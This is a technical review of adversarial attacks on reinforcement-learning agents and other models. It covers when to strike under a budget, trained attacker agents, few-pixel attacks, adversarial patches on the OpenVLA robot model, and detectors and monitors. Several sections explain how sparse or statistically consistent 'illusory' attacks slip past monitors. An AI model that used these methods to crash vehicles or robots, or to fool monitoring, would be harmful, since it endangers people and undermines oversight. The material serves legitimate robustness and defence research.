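### Striking when little is at stake

An attacker who cares most about staying hidden might instead strike when the Q-values have a low variance, meaning that the available actions have similar values. A tiny perturbation should be enough to swap nearly tied actions, and the swap looks like normal behaviour. But each swap also does little harm. In the two invented states above, it would take 40 strikes like the one in the first state to harm the agent as much as one strike in the second.

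Xiao and colleagues used the same variance to choose which early frames to compute a perturbation from, rather than to choose when to attack. They added this single perturbation to every later frame. In the driving simulator TORCS, a perturbation computed from the 20% of early frames with the highest variance did more damage than one computed from the 20% with the lowest.

They also give a proof that altering a high-variance state lowers the return at least as much as altering a low-variance one. One sentence in the proof states this claim backwards, and the proof relies on the extra assumption that higher variance comes with a larger loss from a wrong action, which is not always true. For example, Q-values of 4, 4, 0 and 0 have a higher variance than Q-values of 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0 (5.3 versus 4.2), but taking the worst action instead of the best loses less (4 versus 5).

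### Why a large gap can mislead the attacker

If the agent acts optimally after one wrong move, that move reduces its expected return by the difference between two Q-values. The softmax converts this difference into a gap between 0 and 1 that depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in a game by 100 doesn't change the best way to play, but it turns Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 into 200, 190 and 180 and raises the gap from 0.07 to more than 0.99. A threshold that works in one game may therefore fail in another. Raising the temperature shrinks the gap. For Q-values of 5, 1 and −3, it falls from 0.98 at $T$ = 1 to 0.26 at $T$ = 10.

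A gap near 1 also can't be used to tell bad moments from disastrous ones. Q-values of 50, 10 and −30 give almost the same gap as 5, 1 and −3, although ten times as much is at stake. Against a DQN agent, the attacker could use the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values instead, which ranks moments in the same order whatever the units.

Duplicate actions also distort the gap. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. If an agent assigns a 98% probability to moving up but splits it equally between two equivalent actions, the gap is at most 0.49, so an attack with a threshold of 0.5 would skip that moment.

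An A3C agent's action probabilities are even harder to interpret as a measure of how much is at stake. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) derives a softmax relation between an agent's action probabilities and its action values, but only for an optimal policy. As the temperature in that relation approaches zero, the probability of the best action approaches 1. The gap between its probability and any other action's then also approaches 1 in every state, even where the other actions are nearly as good, so the gap doesn't help an attacker choose when to attack.

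The choice of target action rests on a similar assumption. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also steers agents towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and assumes that training has brought the Q-values close to optimal. If the agent misjudges its options, its least preferred action may be harmless or an improvement. For this reason, *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), a study of game-playing programs, counts a changed move as a successful attack only if a separate examiner finds that the new move changes the value of the position.

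#### Confident on a straight road

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence against using the preference gap to time attacks. Sun and colleagues trained an A3C agent to drive in TORCS with seven steering positions, and compared the preference gap with a measure of how far a wrong action would push the car off the centre of the road. The distance measure was high between steps 105 and 135, when the car was approaching a corner and was unstable and easy to crash. The preference gap was high earlier, between steps 65 and 95, while the car was driving straight. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent earns more reward on the straight, so it strongly prefers one action even though little can go wrong there.

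An attacker guided by the gap needed about 80 strikes in a 400-step episode to match the effect of one strike chosen by predicting where the car would end up. In Pong and Breakout, where the two measures rose and fell together, the gap-guided attacker came much closer, needing 6 and 5 strikes compared with 2 for the predictive attack. These ratios overstate the difference due to timing, because the predictive attack also chose which wrong action to induce instead of always using the least preferred one. The gap has no direct equivalent for an agent that outputs a continuous steering angle, since there is no list of action probabilities to compare.

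#### Recovering from a mistake

A wrong move does little harm if the agent can correct it at the next step. In Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues found that attacking a single step could not stop the paddle from reaching the ball, but attacking two in a row could. Q-values can't show that two nearly harmless moves will lose the point together, because they are calculated as if the agent will act well after the present action.

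Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) make a related objection with small grid worlds in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, the best route to a reward of 1 and the route to a penalty of −1 pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction. A uniform attack pushes the agent off course at that square, which keeps it from reaching the penalty. A timed attack could skip that square, but timed attacks fail in a second grid because they are based on the current state and don't account for where the worst outcome lies. More recent attacks, such as the one in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), take future rewards into account.

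Someone with a simulator can measure how much reward an agent loses after a mistake, including while it recovers. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces an agent's actions with random ones for $n$ steps, returns control to the agent, and records how much less reward it collects over a much longer period. Because this takes many repetitions, the paper also tests signals that need less computation and should rise and fall with the measured loss. It finds that the relationship is often noisy.

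Even a noisy signal can be useful, because the losses are concentrated in a small share of decisions. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates an agent's safety margin, the number of random actions it can take before its loss is likely to exceed a set tolerance. For an A3C agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins accounted for 47% of the losses. On average, each of these decisions contributed about 17 times as much loss as each of the others.

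## Can the best moments be planned or learned?

An attacker who strikes whenever the agent's preference gap crosses a threshold ignores how many strikes remain and whether a better moment is coming. To account for both, the attacker can treat the attack as its own decision problem, choosing at each step whether to strike or wait.

### Keeping count of the strikes left

Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest expected return to which an attacker with $k$ strikes left can hold the agent from state $s$ onwards. If the attacker waits, the agent takes its usual action $\pi(s)$, collects the reward and moves to a new state $s'$, and the attacker still has $k$ strikes. If the attacker strikes, it picks an action from $A(s)$, the set of actions that a permitted perturbation can induce, and has $k-1$ strikes left. The attacker chooses whichever option leaves the agent with less:

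$$V_k(s) = \min\Big\{\, \underbrace{r(s,\pi(s)) + \mathbb{E}\,[V_k(s')]}_{\text{wait}},\;\; \underbrace{\min_{a\in A(s)} \big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[V_{k-1}(s')]\big)}_{\text{strike}} \Big\}.$$

With no strikes left, $V_0(s)$ is the agent's ordinary expected return. Every value is zero after the last step, so the attacker can work backwards from there. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, including anything stored in the agent's memory.

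Suppose an episode has three steps, and a strike at step 1, 2 or 3 does 4, 10 or 1 units of damage to the agent, respectively, regardless of when the other strikes happen. The table shows the total damage the attacker can still do from each step onward.

| Step | One strike left: strike now | One strike left: wait | Two strikes left: strike now | Two strikes left: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
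| 2 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

An attacker with one strike should wait at step 1, but an attacker with two should strike immediately. If the attacker strikes whenever the damage is at least 3, the one-strike attacker wastes its only strike on step 1. Raising the threshold to 5 fixes that, but the two-strike attacker would then skip step 1 and do 10 damage instead of 14. No fixed threshold is right for both budgets, so *Learning to Attack* (2026), which describes an attack on a system that keeps learning while it runs, uses a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time.

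Waiting is also risky when the better moment might not come. If the opportunity at step 2 arises only 30% of the time, the expected value of waiting is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. This is less than the 4 available at step 1, so the attacker should take it.

Tracking the number of strikes left adds little computation. With a budget of ten, the attacker needs 11 values for each state and step, which is far less work than trying every way of placing ten strikes. The main difficulty is the number of states, since four frames of 84 by 84 pixels have far too many possible values to list. The attacker also has to know where each action leads. Practical attacks therefore look only a few steps ahead or train a network to choose when to strike.

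### When a single error does no harm

Now suppose the agent recovers from any single error but loses 20 if it errs twice in a row. A single strike does no damage at any step, so ranking the steps by single-strike damage doesn't help an attacker choose between them. An attacker who placed two strikes at random in a 100-step episode would hit consecutive steps only 2% of the time.

The recursion handles this case if the state records whether the agent has just erred. A strike right after an error is worth 20. For an attacker with two strikes, the first is therefore also worth 20, although it does no damage by itself, but an attacker with only one strike can do no damage. The paddles in Pong and Breakout behaved much like this agent when Sun and colleagues attacked them.

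Control engineers have studied a related problem, in which an attacker jams the radio link between a controller and a machine and the motors keep repeating the last command they received. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, cite two earlier proofs that an attacker who can block a fixed number of updates should block consecutive ones, at least for certain standard controllers. They extend the argument to controllers that choose when to send their next command. Let $E$ measure how far the machine is from balance. If one blocked time unit can multiply $E$ by at most $G^2$, and each command that gets through shrinks it, then

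$$E_{\text{end}} \le E_{\text{start}} \cdot G^{2N} \cdot e^{-\lambda\tau_1} e^{-\lambda\tau_2}\cdots ,$$

where $N$ is the number of blocked units, $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ are the lengths of the gaps between jams, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the controller restores balance. Every gap multiplies the bound by a number below 1, so it is highest when there are no gaps.

The worst case that the bound allows can be far from what happens. For simulated pendulums, the bound implies that a crash takes at least 9 blocked units, but 95% crashed only after 30.

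### Looking a few steps ahead

Sun and colleagues' critical point attack applies planning to a short window. The attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then repeats these steps during the episode:

1. Predict the agent's state $M$ steps ahead if nobody interferes.
2. List every way of forcing the agent's next $N$ actions, where $N$ is at most $M$, and predict the state each would lead to after $M$ steps.
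3. Compare each result with the undisturbed one on a measure of danger.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, carry out those $N$ strikes. Otherwise, wait one step and start again.

In TORCS, the attacker measured danger by the car's distance from the centre of the road. It forced one action, looked three steps ahead and compared 200 steering angles. It identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy, and a single strike usually made the car crash or lose control. In Pong and Breakout, the attacker planned two strikes together.

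The attack still relies on a threshold and doesn't account for anything beyond its window. In the three-step example, an attacker who looked one step ahead with a threshold of 3 would strike at step 1. Looking further ahead helps, but the number of plans grows quickly. With 200 steering angles, there are 40,000 plans for two strikes and 8 million for three. Someone also has to define danger for each task. Sun and colleagues tried using the agent's reward instead, but their predictions of it became inaccurate over longer horizons.

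### Training an attacker

Their second method, the antagonist attack, needs no measure of danger. The attacker trains another agent, the antagonist, whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At every step, the antagonist outputs an action and a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds 0.5 and the budget isn't used up, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the victim take that action.

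Sun and colleagues trained separate antagonists for budgets of one to five strikes. The table shows how many strikes each attack needed to cut the return sharply. The last four tasks are simulated robots with continuous controls.

| Task | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 1 | – |
| Pong | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | 1 |
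| HalfCheetah | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | 3 |

The antagonist's Atari figures are per life, so ruining a whole five-life game of Breakout would take about 15 strikes. The problem statement limits the number of strikes but sets no explicit cap on the size of each perturbation.

The antagonist's input includes the current state but not the number of strikes remaining. Training a separate antagonist for each strike budget solves this only at the start of an episode. After the first strike, an antagonist trained for three strikes has two left, but its input doesn't directly indicate this.

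*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adds the number of remaining strikes to the attacker's input, as the recursion requires, along with the action the victim is about to take. Its attacks on simulated cars turning left across traffic in most cases caused collisions in more than 90% of episodes, with an average of three strikes.

Their training follows the recursion except that it ends the episode as soon as the attacker has used its last strike. This keeps long stretches without attacks from dominating the training data, but it also leaves out any rewards that come after that strike. The attacker therefore can't learn the value of a final strike that causes a crash several steps later.

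Limiting the strikes also makes training unstable, because an attacker with few strikes rarely finds a successful attack. In 2025, Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by collecting successful attacks from earlier attackers and training a network to imitate them. Training then penalizes a new attacker for deviating from this network's behavior, and the penalty shrinks as the attacker improves.

They tested the method on cars trained with three algorithms, in a left turn and a motorway merge, with at most four strikes in an episode of up to 30 steps. The collision rate was between 56% and 83%, compared with at most 2% without an attack. When the attacker was trained without imitation, the rate was between 39% and 83%. Most of the average gain from imitation came from one of the six combinations of algorithm and scenario, where it raised the rate from 39% to 81%. In another, it lowered the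 rate from 66% to 56%.

#### A price instead of a limit

An attacker can also replace the fixed budget with a penalty for each strike. In the three-step example, a penalty of 5 makes only step 2 worth attacking, while a penalty of 3 adds step 1. The attacker then doesn't need to count its strikes, but it can't guarantee how many it will make.

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker in this way. Its reward rises with the share of attacks that change the victim's action and with the victim's loss of reward, and falls with the share of steps attacked. However, the formula rounds the share of steps attacked down to one decimal place, so there is no penalty for attacking fewer than 10% of steps, and the attacker has no direct incentive to go from 9% of steps to 1%.

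### Does learning beat a simple rule?

Haroon and colleagues' comparison of a trained jammer with a simple rule is useful because both had the same information. The rule predicts one time unit ahead and jams for as long as it can whenever the machine would move further from balance. The table shows the results against a standard controller, with jamming times averaged over the episodes that ended in a crash.

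| Machine | Simple rule: jamming time | Trained jammer: jamming time | Simple rule: crashes | Trained jammer: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.08 s | 1.14 s | 87% | 100% |
| Cart with a pole | 0.89 s | 0.88 s | 95% | 100% |
| Quadrotor drone | 2.07 s | 0.76 s | 58% | 100% |

On the first two machines, the trained jammer jammed continuously from the start, in line with the theory's recommendation. It was more reliable than the rule but saved almost no jamming time. On the drone, which can fail by tilting too far, drifting sideways or leaving its height range, the trained jammer usually split its jamming into two blocks and needed about a third of the time.

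Training didn't always find the best schedule. Two other drone controllers chose their own update times. Against these, short, regularly spaced bursts crashed the drone with 0.60 and 0.64 seconds of jamming, while the trained jammer needed 1.07 and 1.24 seconds. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the bursts happened to line up with the controllers' updates. They also suspect that their training reward contributed, because it encouraged constant jamming near balance.

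The jamming was brief but concentrated. Against the standard drone controller, it covered 91% of the time before the crash. Blocking commands also differs from perturbing observations because a jammer can't choose what the machine does next.

### Steering the agent along a route

Lin and colleagues designed the enchanting attack to steer an agent into a particular state, such as a collision with a chosen obstacle. The attacker trains a network to predict future video frames, samples 2,000 sequences of actions, and keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target state. The attacker then samples new sequences similar to those 400, repeats the process a few times, and picks the best sequence. After perturbing the observation so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence, the attacker checks where the agent ends up and plans again.

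For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five Atari games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and are hard to predict. Lin and colleagues chose the targets by running the game with random actions, so the result shows that an attacker can steer an agent, but not how much the attacker can reduce the agent's reward.

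The enchanting attack perturbs every step of the route, so it isn't sparse in time. An attacker could perturb fewer steps by skipping those where the agent would take the planned action anyway.

The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer, which He and colleagues introduced in February 2026, also coordinates perturbations over time without limiting their number. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to generate each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and earlier perturbations. Several attention windows of different lengths let it combine short-term and long-term patterns.

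The "advantage" in the name measures how much more a perturbation is expected to hurt the agent's future return than a typical one in the same state. Training favours perturbations with a high advantage, so the attacker can learn from effective perturbations in otherwise poor attacks. The method cut returns by about 3% more than the best earlier attack that also accounted for future rewards.

Each perturbation must stay within an ℓ2 budget, but the attacker may use one at every step. Attacking now never uses up a later opportunity, so the attacker has no reason to wait. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would choose ten moments out of a thousand.

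### A few pixels in a few frames

The recursion also covers attacks that are sparse in both pixels and time, because a pixel limit only shrinks $A(s)$ to the actions an attacker can induce by changing that many pixels.

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested this combination on six Atari games with agents trained by four algorithms. The attacker sees only the agent's action probabilities. For each chosen frame, a genetic algorithm similar to the one-pixel attack tries up to 400 combinations of pixel positions and values, stopping when the agent's preferred action changes.

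The attacker strikes when the agent's action probabilities have low entropy, meaning that the agent strongly favours a few actions. This timing rule is closely related to the preference gap and involves no planning.

Changing four pixels or fewer in the chosen frames was enough to ruin most agents' play. In Breakout, changing one pixel out of 7,056 cut the reward of all four agents by more than half. A DQN agent had the most extreme result. Its average reward fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of an episode. An agent trained with another algorithm, PPO, lost significant reward after 27 frames.

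Six strikes in a game with five lives is little more than one per life. Sun and colleagues' Breakout agent could recover from any single strike, so agents trained differently on the same game may differ greatly in how well they recover. Qu and colleagues didn't compare their timing with random timing, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing the right frames.

Searching for a pixel takes time that a live attacker may not have. Qu and colleagues sped up the search considerably by starting from the pixel used in the previous attacked frame, and sometimes that pixel worked again without any search.

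Timing is a different problem for attacks on video classifiers, which give one answer for a whole clip. An attacker with a recorded clip can try different sets of frames, so choosing frames is similar to choosing patches in an image, with each frame treated as a group of pixels.

### Harm that outlasts the attack

After the attacker's last strike, any further damage depends entirely on the state the agent is left in. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to bound the harm from an attack that stops after $K$ steps. The expected cost after the attack is exactly the average of $\gamma^K C(s_K)$, where $s_K$ is the state when the attack stops, $C(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$ onwards for undisturbed agents, and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts a cost for each step of delay.

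How bad that state is depends on the attack. In September 2026, Wu, Guo and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Patch Removal* with a version of the robot control model OpenVLA. They pasted a 50-by-50-pixel adversarial patch into both of the robot's camera views, removed it after a while, and checked whether the robot could still finish its task in the remaining time. When they left the patch in place throughout, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with many stages, and from 94% to 20% on the related set LIBERO-Goal.

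A robot might fail after the patch is gone simply because something had blocked its view or because it had made large errors. Wu and colleagues therefore reran each episode with three other disturbances. The first was a patch of the same size with random content. The second added errors to the robot's movements as large as those the adversarial patch caused, but in a new random direction each time. The third added errors of the same size, always in one direction.

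The robot plans its movements in chunks of eight steps, or 0.4 seconds. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it finished the task after the disturbance ended, counted from the moment the adversarial patch first clearly affected its movements.

| Tasks | Chunks since onset | Adversarial patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
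| LIBERO-Long | 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 2 | 75.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 5 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

After five chunks, the robot recovered from the adversarial patch less than half as often as from errors of the same size in a constant direction. Undisturbed robots finished all the compared episodes, so lack of time alone doesn't explain the failures. The difference appeared in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The original OpenVLA, which generates its movements differently, recovered in 3% of LIBERO-Long episodes after the adversarial patch, compared with 42% after the random patch.

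The patch therefore seems to steer the robot into states that are especially hard to escape, though Wu and colleagues couldn't identify why. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, so some might have succeeded with more time.

Five chunks last only two seconds, but the patch was in view for longer. In LIBERO-Long, the robot's movements typically took 58 steps, or 2.9 seconds, to change noticeably. Wu and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging moment to show the patch, so a well-timed burst could do more lasting harm than they found. They tested one kind of patch in simulation, and a printed patch seen from changing angles might have a weaker effect.

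## Are sparse and well-timed attacks harder to notice?

Papers on sparse attacks often treat changing few pixels as a sign of stealth, and papers on timed attacks often treat attacking few frames the same way. Whether a low count hides an attack depends on what the observer looks for. A person looking at a photograph mostly notices pixels that stand out from their neighbours, while a program monitoring an agent may check for frames that don't follow from earlier ones.

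### Few pixels, plainly visible

A sparse attack with no limit on the size of each change usually picks extreme colours. In one example from Croce and Hein, such an attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, about 20 in a 224 by 224 image, but they were plainly visible as bright specks. Another attack changed 2.7% of the pixels in the same image and capped every change at the same small value. The changes were still visible, because even a faint speck shows up against a plain background such as sky. A third attack also changed 2.7% of the pixels, but only in textured regions, where the changes were hardly visible.

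The third attack sets a separate limit for each pixel. For colour channel $j$ of pixel $i$, it measures how much the values vary between the pixel and its two neighbours in the same row, and does the same for the column. It takes the smaller of the two standard deviations and calls its square root $\sigma_{ij}$. The new value must then have the form

$$y_{ij} = (1+\lambda_i\,\sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda_i \le \kappa .$$

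If a pixel lies on a horizontal edge, its row may be perfectly uniform. Then $\sigma_{ij}$ is 0 and the attack can't change the pixel. If the standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.16, as they might be in grass, $\sigma_{ij}$ is 0.3, and with $\kappa$ = 0.4 the value can change by up to 12%. All three channels share one $\lambda_i$, so the pixel mostly gets lighter or darker instead of changing colour.

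Hiding the changes makes the attack weaker. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch reduced robust accuracy to 2.2% when it could change 10 pixels to any colour. The better of two attacks that hide their changes reduced it only to 27.6%, even though it could change 100 pixels.

Experiments with viewers also suggest that the ℓ0 count is a poor measure of visibility. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), participants identified the point at which each of several kinds of image alteration became just noticeable. The number of altered pixels at that point differed vastly between the kinds, though it should have been the same if people judged changes by that number. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected viewers' ratings of attacked images and concluded that the other common norms were also unsuitable for measuring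 perceived change, and that standard image-quality metrics were a better choice.

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports that nearly all of 349 participants could still recognise images with up to 5.6% of the pixels changed, which is 57 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. This doesn't show that the changes were hard to notice, because the participants had to say what the image showed, and someone can recognise a cat while also noticing the coloured dots on it.

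Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that tiny changes are invisible anyway, so a measure of sparsity should depend on how the change is distributed. One of their two measures, the Hoyer measure, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}-\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1} .$$

The Hoyer measure is 0 when all changes are the same size and 1 when only one feature changes. Suppose an attack on a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels changes one pixel by 0.5 and every other pixel by 0.001. The ℓ0 count is 1,024, the highest possible, but the Hoyer measure is 0.93.

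Duhme and colleagues then compared attacks under norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2, choosing budgets that cut each model's accuracy to a third. Exponents of 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparsity and smoothness, where smoothness means that neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. They measured both properties with formulas rather than viewers' judgements, so the result doesn't show that such attacks are the hardest to see.

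### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes?

Attacks with an ℓ1 budget usually choose to spend it on a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, published in October, tested whether the attacks depend on that choice. They kept the total budget $B$ and added a cap $c$ on each colour value:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1 .$$

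They ran three ℓ1 attacks on six undefended networks, giving 18 settings. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. In each setting, they looked for the tightest cap on the largest change at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough every time. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%.

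The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which excluded anything below 95%. The size of the caps is more informative. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, one attack succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255. Without the cap, the attack could use its budget of 20 by changing only 20 colour values, but with it the attack has to change at least 1,275 to use the same budget. On standard networks, ℓ1 attacks therefore do not need concentrated changes, and an attacker can usually avoid bright specks by spreading the change out, with little loss of success.

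Clipping the perturbation after computing it would have given a very different result. Suppose four features lower a model's score by 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 per unit of change, and the attacker has a total budget of 1. With no cap on the change to each feature, the attacker uses the whole budget on the first feature and lowers the score by 1. Clipping that change to 0.25 lowers the score by only 0.25 and leaves three quarters of the budget unused. An attacker who knows about the cap from the start changes all four features by 0.25 and lowers the score by 0.925.

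Shirian and colleagues enforced the cap on perturbation size at every step of the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, two attacks run this way each succeeded about 92% of the time. Clipping the perturbations only after the attacks had finished gave success rates of 47% for the first and 4% for the second. The second attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so clipping probably removed changes it needed to succeed.

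The capped changes also scored lower on two learned measures of image difference, LPIPS and DISTS. On ResNet-50, the 4/255 cap reduced the median distance by 68% on LPIPS and 62% on DISTS. Shirian and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the changes are invisible to people.

Some of the uncapped attacks were also weaker than they should have been. On an ImageNet transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some that work. With a stronger uncapped attack, the share of success kept under a cap would be smaller. Results were more mixed for networks trained to resist attacks. On two of them, one attack met the 95% criterion only without a cap.

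### Detectors that look at a batch of inputs

A program can look for patterns that people don't see. *USAD*, a June 2026 paper by Zhou, Tian and colleagues, describes a detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. The detector combines two measures. One compares how widely the features are spread in the two sets. The other adds random noise to each image many times and compares how the features change, since an attacked image often lies close to a decision boundary and its features tend to be less stable.

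USAD tests whether a difference is large enough for an alarm by mixing the two sets, splitting the result at random many times and recomputing the combined measure for each split. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

USAD detected nearly every batch of CIFAR-10 images attacked by Sparse-PGD, even with only 10 changed pixels per image. It did about as well against ℓ1 attacks. However, the sparse attackers did not know about the detector, and every image in the test batches was adversarial.

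Zhou and colleagues tested informed attackers only with dense attacks. Against an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, USAD still caught 82% of batches of 10 images and every batch of 30. Another attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's method, reduced detection to 45% with batches of 50. The spread measure was easier to fool than the noise measure. On its own, it caught every batch of 10 before the attacker adapted and only 19% afterwards. USAD depended on the spread measure to detect the weakest ℓ1 attack. That measure alone caught 98% of batches, while the noise measure alone caught 23%. An informed sparse attacker might therefore evade detection much more often than the published results suggest.

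Attacking only a few inputs also helps the attacker avoid detection. The table shows how often USAD raised an alarm when dense PGD altered only some of the images in a batch.

| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

With one attacked image in a batch of 50, USAD raised an alarm about as often as it would on clean images. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when the share of attacked images is halved, the defender needs roughly four times as much data for the same chance of detection. Collecting more queries eventually stops helping unless the defender also collects more clean images for comparison.

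### How many strikes can a monitor miss?

The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose a monitor checks every frame and flags each attacked one with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The chance that it flags none of $n$ attacked frames is $0.98^n$. In a 1,000-step episode, a uniform attack has about a 2 in a billion chance of escaping notice. An attack on a quarter of the steps, the rate at which the preference-gap attack matched a uniform one on Atari, has a 0.6% chance. An attack on five steps has a 90% chance, and an attack on about 34 steps has an even chance.

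A real monitor also flags some clean frames. If it flagged each clean frame with probability 0.001, it would flag at least one frame in 63% of clean episodes, so the defender might wait for four flags before raising an alarm.

| Attacked frames out of 1,000 | No attacked frame flagged | Alarm after four flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 250 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002% | over 99.99% |

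Five strikes barely raise the alarm rate above that of a clean episode, but 250 usually trigger an alarm. Attacking only a quarter of the steps saves the attacker effort, but the attack may still be easy to detect.

Consecutive frames look alike, so a monitor that misses one altered frame may miss the next for the same reason. Detections would then not be independent, and a long run of similar strikes would escape more often than the table shows. The calculation also depends on the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor caught 90% of attacked frames, even five strikes would all escape in only one of every 100,000 episodes.

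### Predicting the next frame

A monitor for an agent can use information that a single image doesn't contain, because each frame should follow from the previous frames and the agent's actions. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the preference-gap attack paper, describes a detector based on this idea. A trained network predicts the current frame from recent frames and actions. The detector then runs the agent's policy on both the predicted and observed frames and sums the absolute differences between the resulting action probabilities.

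Suppose the policy gives moving up a probability of 0.9 and moving down 0.1 for the predicted frame. If it gives 0.85 and 0.15 for the observed frame, the differences add up to 0.1, which could be ordinary prediction error. If it gives 0.2 and 0.8, they add up to 1.4, and the detector reports an attack. Differences between the frames therefore matter only if they affect the agent's choice.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on five Atari games, using three attack methods that changed no pixel value by more than 0.003. The attacker attacked each step with probability one half, and the evaluation counted only attacks that changed the agent's action. The detector compared favourably with three others that examine one frame at a time. But it depended heavily on accurate prediction, which is much harder outside games and controlled laboratories. The agent can also act on the predicted frame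 during an attack, which helped keep its return high.

Isolated strikes might be easier for this detector to recognise, because the frames before each one are clean and should give a good prediction. But when strikes are rare, a larger share of its alarms are false. Suppose it catches 95% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 frames are attacked, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only five are attacked, it raises about five correct alarms and ten false ones. The Atari results therefore don't show how useful the detector would be against a handful of strikes.

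The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector. Lin and colleagues suggest that an informed attacker could start altering frames earlier to spoil the prediction, but would then need more strikes and be easier to spot. They leave defence against informed attackers as an open problem.

### False observations that fit together

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks to get past monitors that check for consistency. Their attacker tries to lower the agent's return while keeping the whole sequence of observations and actions statistically close to normal. If $\rho$ is the distribution of these sequences without an attack and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack $\nu$, the constraint is

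$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \epsilon .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Here $\epsilon$ limits how detectable the attack is, rather than how much any feature changes. If $\epsilon$ is zero, no test on the agent's observations and actions can detect the attack better than guessing.

In a one-step example, the world starts in state A one third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the agent must choose the action that matches the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable over many episodes. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state A and lies half the time in state B, so the agent still sees A one third of the time, as it would without an attack. The expected return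 is then 1/6, so this attack does less damage but is undetectable.

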